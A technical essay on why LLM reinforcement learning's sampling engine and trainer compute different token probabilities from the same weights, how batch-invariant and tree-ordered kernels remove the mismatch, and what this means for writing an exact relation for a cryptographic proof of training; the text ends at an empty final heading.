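# Numerical mismatch between sampling and training engines, and what a proof of reinforcement learning can state

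## One reinforcement learning step and the statement a proof needs

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a language model, usually after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote. During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a set of tasks, a program scores them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming.

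A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a developer carried out a stated training computation. Outsiders want such proofs because they currently have to take the developer's word. Weights and training data are usually private, so users and regulators often cannot tell whether a released model has the properties its developer attributes to its training (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *zkLLMPoT*). The EU's AI Act also relies on self-reporting to enforce its threshold of around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations of training for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

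Proving a computation requires an exact statement of what was computed. Such a statement is hard to write for reinforcement learning because two different programs compute the model's probability of a word, and they get different numbers from the same weights.

### Sampling and scoring a rollout

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, call it h, the model passes the tokens through many layers of matrix multiplications and arrives at one number z for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

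π(v | h) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. These sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution. A common method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so that the first token covers the interval from 0 to 0.665, the second the interval up to 0.910 and the third the rest. A pseudorandom generator, started from a number called the seed, produces a value between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token whose interval contains that value. A value of 0.7 selects the second token. The program appends the token to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers and always takes the most probable token. With either method,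 fixing the weights, the prompt and the seed fixes the whole response, provided that the computed probabilities are also fixed.

A response sampled during reinforcement learning is called a rollout, and each rollout receives a reward. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it may depend on whether the code passes its tests. When no program can check the answer, a second model trained to predict human judgments can provide the reward.

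### The REINFORCE gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the sum over all possible responses y of π(y) R(y), where π(y) is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible responses. Policy-gradient methods get around this with a piece of calculus, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

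∇ Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from π. A program can estimate it by sampling a few responses and averaging over those. The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. With θ for the weights, α for the learning rate and hₜ for the prompt together with all tokens before position t, one rollout changes the weights to

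θ′ = θ + α · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

Lambert reads the formula as two factors. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make the sampled token more likely, and A measures how good the result was. In the three-token example, suppose the program drew the second token and A is 1. The gradient of that token's log-probability is 1 minus its probability with respect to its own logit, and minus the corresponding token's probability with respect to each other logit. This gives −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. A step of 0.1 in that direction raises the second token's probability from 24.5 to 27.1 percent. In a real model, the chain rule carries the gradient from the logits back to every weight.

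The factor A, the advantage, is normally the reward minus a baseline, which makes the estimate less noisy. GRPO, an algorithm common in reasoning work, samples several rollouts for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This normalization complicates a proof because each rollout's weight in the update depends on the rewards of the others, so an error in one rollout's reward affects the whole group.

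The derivation also uses π in two places, as the distribution that produces the responses and as the function inside the logarithm. REINFORCE requires the two to be the same.

### Why production systems use two programs

In practice they differ. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote the REINFORCE update first in its textbook form and then as common frameworks run it, with vLLM generating the rollouts and FSDP computing the gradients. vLLM, like SGLang, is an inference engine, a program built to generate text quickly. FSDP and Megatron are trainers, which take finished rollouts, recompute the token probabilities and update the weights.

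The division exists for speed. Generation is sequential because the model needs each token before it can compute the probabilities for the next. *Infinite Sampling* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the engine doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token and every rollout in progress. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory bandwidth is mainly what limits generation speed, since the hardware has to load the weights and caches repeatedly. Inference engines therefore batch many unfinished responses together and manage their caches carefully.

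A trainer receives the complete response, so it can process all positions in parallel, but it also has to run the computation backwards to obtain gradients. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a production framework, reports that rollouts vary in length and may pause to call outside tools, whereas training needs tightly synchronized computation across many chips.

Generation also takes much of the time in each step. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that rollouts took 49 percent of the average step's time on one workload and 58 percent on a variant with longer reasoning. Earlier measurements they collected range from about 70 to over 90 percent. A single round of rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL*. A developer could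 sample with the trainer and have only one program to worry about, but this would slow down what is often the longest part of every step.

So there are two probabilities for each token. The sampling probability, q, is the one the inference engine gave the token when it drew it. The trainer probability, p, is the one the trainer computes for the same token after the same preceding text. The whole gap between them is the training-inference mismatch, and Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split it exactly into two parts. Let p₀ be the probability that the trainer would compute if it held the weights the engine used for sampling. Then

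log p − log q = (log p − log p₀) + (log p₀ − log q)

The first bracket is the policy lag. It arises when the engine samples with old weights after the trainer has updated them, as happens in systems that overlap sampling and training to save time. The second bracket is the numerical discrepancy, which remains even when both programs have identical weights. Li and colleagues also list mismatches that careful configuration removes. For instance, an engine may report probabilities from a different distribution than the one it sampled from, or the framework may convert the text back into tokens and get a different sequence.

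Policy lag is not hard to handle in a proof, even if it causes trouble in training, because a statement about the step can name the older weights as the source of the rollouts. The numerical discrepancy is harder to state because the inputs one would ordinarily list are the same for the sampling and training programs.

### Rounding, with an example

The discrepancy begins with rounding. A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and most language-model training uses a 16-bit format called BF16. It has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent, which sets the range, and seven for a fraction, which sets the precision (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). The next number BF16 can store after 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁷, or about 1.0078. Between 256 and 512, the same seven bits cover an interval 256 times as wide as the interval from 1 to 2, so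 the gap between neighbours is 256 × 2⁻⁷ = 2, and BF16 can store 256 and 258 but not 257.

*SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on private inference, states that floating-point addition rounds the exact sum to the nearest number the format can hold. If two numbers are equally near, the usual convention picks the one whose last fraction bit is zero. Because of this rounding, adding 256, 1 and 1 in two different orders can give different results.

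- (256 + 1) + 1. The exact sum in the bracket is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The fraction bits of 256 are 0000000 and those of 258 are 0000001, so the tie goes to 256. Adding the second 1 repeats the same step, and the result is 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1). The bracket is exactly 2. The sum 256 + 2 is 258, which the format can hold, so the result is 258.

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, so the grouping of the terms can change the result. Many GPU routines reduce the rounding error by keeping their running sums in a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits, but the same example still works in that format with 16,777,216 in place of 256.

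When a language model multiplies matrices, each entry in the result is a sum of perhaps thousands of products. A GPU divides these products among parallel units and then combines the partial sums. The grouping affects rounding, and it depends on which routine, or kernel, the GPU runs and often on how many other requests share the batch. An inference engine and a trainer use different kernels, so they round differently, and the small differences propagate through the layers to the logits and then to the probabilities.

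Given the kernels and the order of additions, the sampling and training programs each compute a definite function of the weights and the text. The two functions differ, though both are called "the model", so the mismatch between them is not random noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) showed that the rounding decisions can be predicted exactly and reproduced by simulating a GPU in software.

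### What a proof establishes

A commitment is a short value, such as a hash, that a developer publishes to fix a piece of data without revealing it. Its important property is binding. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that binding prevents a model provider from coming up with two different sets of weights for the same commitment. Binding applies to the exact bits, so a commitment to one set of weights will not open to another set that differs only in the last bit of one number.

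A proof concerns a relation, which is a precise condition on some public values and some private data, called the witness. For example, *ZKBoost* (2026) is a proof system for XGBoost, a method that builds collections of decision trees. Its public values are commitments to a dataset and a model, its witness is the dataset and model themselves, and its relation requires that the training algorithm, run on that dataset, returns that model.

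Liang and colleagues define the properties that such a system should have. Completeness means that if the private data satisfies the relation, an honest prover can produce a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that any dishonest prover has only a negligible probability of getting the verifier to accept a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the private data beyond the truth of the statement. None of these properties protects against a badly chosen relation, because a proof covers only what the relation includes.

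### The simplest relation for one step

The relation is easy to sketch for training in general. *Training Witnesses* (2026) treats a training step as a deterministic procedure that takes the current weights, optimizer state, data and any random seeds as inputs and returns the next weights and optimizer state. In pre-training, the data is a fixed corpus that the developer can commit to before the run begins.

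Reinforcement learning generates its data during training, so the relation has to cover the sampling as well as the weight update. If it accepted the rollouts as given, a developer could write the responses by hand, or copy them from another company's model, and still obtain a valid proof that the new weights followed from them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for text generation, gives the sampling part in its standard form: the response equals F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, fixed by a public commitment, x is the prompt, and r is a seed that the party running the model did not choose. A developer who could choose the seed could try thousands of them and keep the one that produced the most convenient rollouts.

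With both halves together, and one prompt for simplicity, the public values are the prompt x, the learning rate α, the reward function R, a commitment to the seed, and commitments C and C′ to the weights before and after the step. The witness consists of the seed r, the two sets of weights θ and θ′, and the rollout y. The relation holds if the seed matches its commitment and

C = Commit(θ) and C′ = Commit(θ′)

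y = Sample(π, x, r)

θ′ = θ + α · R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

where π is the model's probability at weights θ. A real step has many prompts, several rollouts for each, a baseline and an optimizer with a memory of its own. All of that makes the relation longer without changing its logic. A sound proof of it would rule out substituted weights, invented rollouts and inflated rewards, which is most of what an outsider would want to know about the step.

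### How an honest run fails it

The relation uses π for both sampling and differentiation, but the run it describes used a different function for each.

Suppose first that π means the trainer's function, p. The update condition then holds, because the trainer did compute that gradient, but the sampling condition may not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a case in which Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, ran in BF16 on a competition mathematics problem. Decoding was greedy, so no random numbers were involved. After "The problem states", the inference engine continued with "that". The trainer, with the same weights and the same preceding text, gave its highest probability, about 56 percent, to a colon and a line break. Under p, the model would not have written the recorded rollout, so the check rejects it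 even though nobody cheated.

Random sampling does not avoid the problem. If the first token's stretch ends at 0.665 in the engine and at 0.664 in the trainer, a random value of 0.6645 selects different tokens in the two programs. This will be rare for any one token, but rollouts are long. If the programs differ on one token in 10,000, a rollout of 10,000 tokens has about a 37 percent chance of passing, and a step with several hundred such rollouts will practically never pass.

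If π means the engine's function, q, the rollout satisfies its condition but the weight update does not. The developer's new weights came from the gradient of log p, while the relation requires the gradient of log q, which no program in the run computed. The two would probably be close, but that isn't enough, because the commitment C′ binds the exact bits of θ′.

The proof system is still complete in both cases, because completeness means only that a prover with a valid witness can produce a proof. The honest developer's real weights, seed and rollout together do not satisfy the relation, so they are not a valid witness. The relation could be loosened to accept small differences, but dishonest developers would get the same tolerance, and someone would have to work out what they could do with it.

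Solberg writes that floating-point inference is "not a function of its inputs", because the results change with the kernel, the shape of the batch and the order of the additions. The MIRI result suggests that the usual list of inputs is too short. On either description, "the model's probability" is too vague to use in a relation. Choosing a proof system doesn't by itself solve this problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that earlier proof systems for machine learning work in finite fields, where arithmetic is exact and associative, and that developers must first convert a model to fixed-point numbers. The converted model is a third function, which neither the sampling engine nor the training engine computes in an ordinary run.

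An honest developer can satisfy the relation only if it defines each π as a specific one of these functions. The choice determines what the verifier learns about the run and how much of the run the developer has to change.

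## Why identical weights give different numbers, and kernels that prevent it

To define π as one exact function, a developer has to list everything that can change its output bits. This includes the weights and the text, as well as settings that engineers normally choose for speed, such as the number of requests in a batch, the number of GPUs that share a matrix, and the numeric formats of intermediate results.

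### Settings that change the result

Batch size is the setting that changes most often. A GPU has many cores and runs fastest when all of them have work. In a large batch, each core can take some of the requests and compute their sums in full. In a small batch, there are more cores than requests, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial results at the end. The same request's additions are therefore grouped differently depending on how busy the engine is.

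In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated this with a few lines of code that multiply one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row would be equal in exact arithmetic, but they differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because its large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, which makes the rounding errors large relative to the result.

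The output of attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, also depends on how the sampling engine divides up a request. The engine processes the prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then decodes one token at a time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a request that prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 groups its attention sums differently than one that prefills all 150. Every rollout combines prefill and decoding, while a trainer processes the finished text in one pass. The sampling engine and the trainer can therefore produce different numbers even if they run the same attention kernel.

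Engines also often split single matrices across several GPUs (tensor parallelism). Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* why this affects results in only some layers. Adding GPUs changes nothing in layers where each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs. But in the last layer of each attention and feed-forward block, each GPU holds only some of the terms of every sum, and the GPUs then add their partial sums together. A sum of 4,096 terms becomes four partial sums of 1,024 terms on four GPUs, or eight of 512 on eight. Rollout engines typically split matrices across many GPUs for speed, whereas a trainer such as FSDP normally doesn't split the sums at all. Changing only the number of GPUs that share each matrix shifted the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a set of competition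 mathematics problems, by over 4 percent.

The two programs also differ in how they package operations into kernels. Compilers often merge several operations into one kernel to save trips to memory, which engineers call fusion. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAX*, describe how fusion separated the two programs in Apple's reinforcement learning framework. Their example is RMSNorm, which rescales a vector x by its root mean square:

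RMSNorm(x) = w · x / √(mean of x²)

where w is a learned weight for each entry. In the inference engine, the compiler may fuse RMSNorm with a neighbouring operation, such as the addition of the layer's input to its output. The trainer needs RMSNorm's own output again for the gradients. It has to write that output to memory, so the compiler cannot fuse the operations and produces kernels with a different order of arithmetic.

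In RLAX, the trainer and the inference engine came from the same code base, and both ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, whose matrix units always add in a fixed order. Their log-probabilities still disagreed. Zhou and colleagues made the trainer discard most of its saved intermediate results and recompute them when needed, which let its forward computation follow the engine's fusion pattern. This slowed the trainer but added less than 10 percent to the total run time, because generation was the bottleneck. The differences in log-probability became smaller and steadier, though Zhou and colleagues do not report bitwise equality.

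Sometimes the two programs use different algorithms. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) examines Gated DeltaNet, a replacement for standard attention in some recent Qwen models that needs less computation. Training systems evaluate it in parallel over chunks of text, while inference engines update a running state token by token. The two methods are mathematically identical, but in one comparison their outputs for a single layer differed by up to 0.25.

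Fusion also affects where a program rounds. Separate kernels commonly pass results to each other in BF16, while a fused kernel can hold them in 32 bits. For example, a fused kernel that computes (256 + 1) + 1 and holds the intermediate 257 in 32 bits gets 258, while a cast (conversion) to BF16 between the two additions rounds 257 back to 256. Developers can shrink these differences by making both programs round in the same places, or by using FP16, a 16-bit format with more fraction bits than BF16.

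Some developers quantize the sampling engine, which means storing weights or cached values in 8 bits or fewer so that they load faster. Quantizing the weights gives the engine a rounded copy of the trainer's weights, which moves the two sets of probabilities further apart. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* quantizes rollouts aggressively as a hard test for its correction method. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls an 8-bit KV cache unsafe for reinforcement learning. Quantization can also make the results for one request depend on the other requests processed with it. The FP8 format covers a narrow range, so engines often rescale a whole array of intermediate values according to its largest entry. If the array holds values from several requests, a large entry from one request changes the rounding for all the others.

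Most of these differences start small, but expert routing can immediately turn a small difference into a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If the last expert selected scores 0.2501 and the next scores 0.2500, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can reverse their order and send the token through different weights. Zhang and colleagues consider the mismatch much more severe in these models than in others.

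Wang (2026) describes Rollout Routing Replay, which records the experts that the engine chose for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. This stops the flips but leaves the ordinary rounding differences. In a proof, the recorded choices would become part of the witness, and the relation would need some condition on them to keep a developer from picking the experts at will.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

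Thinking Machines Lab tested how much these numerical differences change the text a user reads. Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They used greedy decoding, so in exact arithmetic every answer would have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

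All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After a split like this, the two groups have different preceding text, so every later token comes from a different distribution.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that such results during text generation do not come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. That order can make rounding vary at random when the cores use atomic adds, in which each core adds its partial result to a shared total as it finishes. The lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. A language model's forward pass, the computation that leads from text to probabilities, normally contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough rows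 to keep the cores busy without splitting sums, and a kernel that does split them can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

The load on the server varies, however. The server batches each request with others in progress, and the batch size determines how the kernels split their sums. If the server received the same requests and batched them the same way, it would return exactly the same bits. No single user can control which other requests arrive or how the server batches them, so the results seem random to each user.

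When Thinking Machines Lab switched to kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out identical. Thread order could also explain this result alone, if the old kernels had used atomic adds. Together with the repeated matrix multiplication, though, the result is good evidence that batch size was the cause. RLAX points to the same conclusion, since its two programs disagreed even though its chips had no random ordering.

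People use "deterministic" for two different properties. Run-to-run determinism means that a program returns the same bits when it runs again on exactly the same inputs, including all the other requests in the batch. Batch invariance is stronger. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines it as a request's output staying bitwise identical regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it, and the request's position, as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

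Xin and colleagues write the output of an engine as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the hardware and software it runs on, T a set of fixed kernel settings, and B the state of the batch. Batch invariance means that F has the same value for every B.

With run-to-run determinism alone, a relation could still define π exactly, but the prover would have to supply B for every token of every rollout. The prover would therefore have to record and prove what each batch contained and how the engine divided its work. Batch invariance removes B from the definition, so the relation needs only the inputs that a developer can fix before the run.

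Repeating the batches is not a practical way to get the same effect. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide for users of the open-source training framework verl, points out that models that call external tools wait for different lengths of time in each run, so no setting can make their requests reach the engine in the same order. The guide recommends single-turn rollouts for bitwise reproducibility.

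### Kernels with a fixed order of additions

Most operations in a transformer treat each number separately, so the batch cannot affect them. Thinking Machines Lab needed new versions of only RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add numbers together.

RMSNorm is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The kernel assigns each vector to one core, which adds up all of its squares. If the batch grows, each core handles several vectors in turn, and the order of additions within each vector stays the same. If the batch is too small to occupy every core, an ordinary kernel would split each vector's sum across the spare cores, which changes the order of additions. The batch-invariant kernel leaves those cores idle.

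For matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core, which again computes each of its sums from beginning to end. A 1,024 by 1,024 output cut into 128 by 128 tiles gives only 64 tiles, too few to keep a modern GPU busy. Standard libraries then split each sum among several cores, a method called split-K. They may also switch to a different instruction for the tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units, and each instruction can add numbers in a different order. To keep the order fixed, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for matrices of every shape. It ran about 20 percent slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

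Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, some of which are already in the KV cache and some of which are new. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, they fill exactly four blocks, so the additions are grouped differently. The batch-invariant version writes the new tokens into the cache before it starts, so the blocks are always the same.

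Decoding creates another difficulty because kernels have to split the long sum over earlier tokens to run at a reasonable speed. Each request has just one new token, so there is little other work to divide. Kernels normally set the number of pieces high enough to occupy the GPU, then divide the sum evenly. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four pieces, each piece has 250, but a different load would change the number of pieces. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. With pieces of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always divide into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

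LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how developers built these methods into SGLang, which required changing the scheduler as well as the kernels. SGLang processes long prompts in chunks and normally fills each chunk as much as possible, so the length of one prompt can determine where the next is cut. In deterministic mode, it cuts prompts only at multiples of the attention kernel's piece size. In tests with 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced the same output.

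The same work made random sampling reproducible. PyTorch's usual sampling function can give different results in different batches, even with the same seed. The replacement uses a hash of the seed to generate a random number for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. The sampled token then depends only on the logits and the seed, as the condition y = Sample(π, x, r) requires.

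Xin and colleagues later found an exception in SGLang, whose seeded rollouts changed in all 20 test cases where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. The rollouts did not change when every request used ordinary temperature sampling, so a developer could avoid the problem by keeping other kinds of requests out of the rollout batches.

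Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can depend on the batch if the engine uses it to choose between kernels, because two batch-invariant kernels can round differently from each other. Attention software may choose its tile width based on the batch, and communication software may choose how to add across GPUs based on the amount of data. SGLang and vLLM avoid this in their deterministic modes by allowing only one conservative kernel for each operation.

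Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the choice between them. It analyses the code that selects kernels, finds the smallest set of batch-dependent values that determine the selection, and sets them to constants before the engine starts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, nine constants were enough. *CoRun* (2026) uses a simpler method, padding batches to a fixed shape. Its kernels then only need to be position-invariant, which means that a request's result stays the same when its position in the batch or the other requests in it change, as long as the batch's shape does not. Many kernels that are not fully batch-invariant meet this condition.

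### The price of batch invariance

Thinking Machines Lab timed its kernels on a one-GPU server running Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short sequences took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, which is still about 62 percent longer than standard vLLM. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's deterministic mode, ranging from 24 to 46 percent across two attention libraries and three workloads resembling rollouts. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

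More recent tests on larger systems showed much greater slowdowns. Xin and colleagues served Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs and measured the delay per output token. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The worst slowdowns occurred when servers could not keep up with arriving requests and their queues kept growing. Detent's median delay was only 8 to 11 percent above normal on average, but this required tuning it for each workload. With settings tuned for a different workload, one test took more than four times as long.

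In reinforcement learning, the engine works through a fixed set of prompts, so a server with a growing queue isn't a good model of it. For seeded rollouts of 1,024 tokens, Detent reached 84 to 92 percent of the normal throughput and was 1.15 to 1.35 times as fast as SGLang's deterministic mode. These ratios imply that SGLang's mode reached roughly 65 to 80 percent of normal throughput, which is close to what LMSYS reported. The slowdown is considerable when rollouts take at least half of every training step, but a developer could accept it if a proof were valuable enough.

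### The same sum on one GPU or eight

With tensor parallelism, batch-invariant kernels can still give different results when the number of GPUs changes. They add terms in a fixed order within each GPU, but how the terms are split between GPUs depends on how many there are. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt in 12 configurations, combining four GPU counts with three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B gave 12 different responses per prompt with standard kernels and an average of 7.87 with batch-invariant ones.

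Their solution, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is to add in the pattern of a tree. Suppose a sum has eight blocks of terms, t₁ to t₈. A standard kernel on one GPU adds them one after another, while two GPUs add four each and then combine the totals. These are different groupings. Zhang and colleagues always use

((t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)) + ((t₅ + t₆) + (t₇ + t₈))

One GPU can compute the whole expression. With two GPUs, each computes one of the large brackets, and with four, each computes one of the pairs. The GPUs then add their results together following the same brackets, so the rounding is always the same. With these kernels, which the paper calls Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, all the configurations gave identical responses to each prompt, and the probabilities matched bit for bit.

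The tree slows the GPUs because they must store more partial results. For large batches, the matrix multiplication kernel ran at about 63 percent of the speed of cuBLAS. In tests of Qwen3-8B on four GPUs, tree-ordered sums and batch-invariant kernels together made responses take 22 to 63 percent longer. Zhang and colleagues describe the kernels as a demonstration, not yet optimized.

Jiang lists which ways of dividing the work among GPUs, besides tensor parallelism, affect rounding. Placing whole layers on different GPUs has no effect as long as the number format at the boundary stays fixed. Dividing requests among copies of the model changes only the batch, so batch-invariant kernels prevent any resulting difference. Spreading experts across GPUs, or dividing one long text among them, can change the order of a sum and needs separate treatment.

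### Matching the trainer to the engine

A batch-invariant engine gives each token one definite sampling probability, q, but the trainer's probability, p, may still differ. For p and q to be bitwise equal, the trainer and the sampling engine must do the same arithmetic in the same order.

Xin and colleagues paired SGLang's deterministic mode with a trainer that used batch-invariant operations, and the two agreed bit for bit on only 10 to 64 percent of the tokens in each step. With standard software, the figure was 1 to 48 percent. Under Detent, where the trainer used the same kernels and settings as the engine, every token matched.

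Developers combined SGLang's deterministic mode with a training framework called slime and ran the same training twice, producing identical curves. These results from LMSYS also concern reproducibility and do not show that p equals q. LMSYS listed equality between the engine and the trainer as future work.

Thinking Machines Lab made the sampling engine and the trainer match exactly. Its researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL model on mathematics problems in three ways and tracked the KL divergence between the engine and the trainer, which is zero only when their distributions are identical. In an ordinary run, the divergence spiked and the reward collapsed around step 318. With a correction for the mismatch, the divergence stayed near 0.001 and training was smooth. With identical arithmetic in both programs, the divergence was zero throughout and training was smooth without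 the correction.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a joint project in which the vLLM team and the developers of TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, repeated this with open-source software. They checked every kernel in the forward pass, imported vLLM's versions into the trainer, and wrote new code for the gradients. Training Qwen3 1.7B on grade-school mathematics problems then gave a divergence of exactly zero. The project still had two copies of the model's code, and the developers warned that any small change to one would break the match. By May 2026, according to PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026), TorchTitan offered bitwise parity in compiled code, which ran many times faster than TorchTitan's uncompiled version.

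IsoExec adds a machine-readable description of the arithmetic, which Jiang calls an execution contract. For each part of the model, the contract specifies the kernel, the format of the running sums, and the number of pieces in each sum. The trainer (Megatron) and the engine (vLLM) compare hashes of the contract, and the software rejects any number of GPUs for which the developers haven't shown that the results match. The contract is close to a written definition of π, and a developer could publish its hash next to the commitment to the weights. Jiang claims zero mismatch only for the operations in the contract, and reports an upper bound on the average difference for the whole model.

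Model developers now use such kernels too. The most detailed account so far is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It describes batch-invariant kernels for pre-training, post-training and inference, designed to give bitwise agreement between the three. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout and wrote two attention kernels for decoding. One keeps each sequence on a single core, and the other spreads it over several cores to use the GPU better when few sequences remain. Both add in the same order. The report describes the overhead as minimal but gives no figure for a complete training step. Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* reports bitwise equality between the company's trainer and its serving engine for one method of fine-tuning GLM-5.2. ByteDance's VeXact, a research tool presented in *Diagnosing Training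 Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026), provides the same equality.

The published costs vary widely.

| Source | Test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Reinforcement learning, Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4 times as slow |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inference only, Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | 22 to 63 percent more time |
| Jiang | Reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight GPUs | 25 percent more time per step |
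| Xin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B | Up to 4 percent more time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 18 percent more time per token |

The baselines differ, so the table is not a ranking. The vLLM figure comes from an early demonstration without compiled code. The slowdown also depends on the model's design. For Gated DeltaNet, an earlier solution made the trainer process text token by token, as the sampling engine does, which made training on mathematics two to three times slower. Jiang's version computes the running state at the start of each chunk, then processes all the chunks in parallel. With this version, a training pass through one Gated DeltaNet layer takes 1.43 times as long as normal, compared with 4.42 times for the token-by-token method.

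Several of these groups also found that models learned better when the two programs matched. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on grade-school mathematics, the share of problems solved on the first attempt reached 73 percent with equal probabilities, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels alone, and 60 percent with standard kernels. Xin and colleagues' matched run stayed stable under a training recipe known to collapse in BF16. Jiang, however, saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. These comparisons involve few runs, and the benefit may depend on the model or take longer than 50 steps to appear. A developer who wants a proof has a reason to match the two programs even if learning doesn't improve.

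Equality between p and q concerns only the forward pass. The relation also requires the verifier to reproduce the new weights θ′ bit for bit, and these depend on the gradient. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the backward pass of FlashAttention, a standard attention kernel, is one of the few common operations in language models where avoiding atomic adds slows the computation considerably. With atomic adds, the random order in which threads finish can change the rounding of the gradient. A run could therefore have zero divergence between p and q at every step and still produce different weights each time it is repeated.

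The slime developers got reproducible gradients by going back to an older version of FlashAttention, turning on Megatron's deterministic mode and making GPUs always exchange data by the same method. DeepSeek gave each core its own memory for partial gradients, then added the gradients in a fixed order. An exact proof of the update requires the backward pass to give the same result on every run, as well as equal probabilities in the forward pass.

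### What changes on another type of GPU

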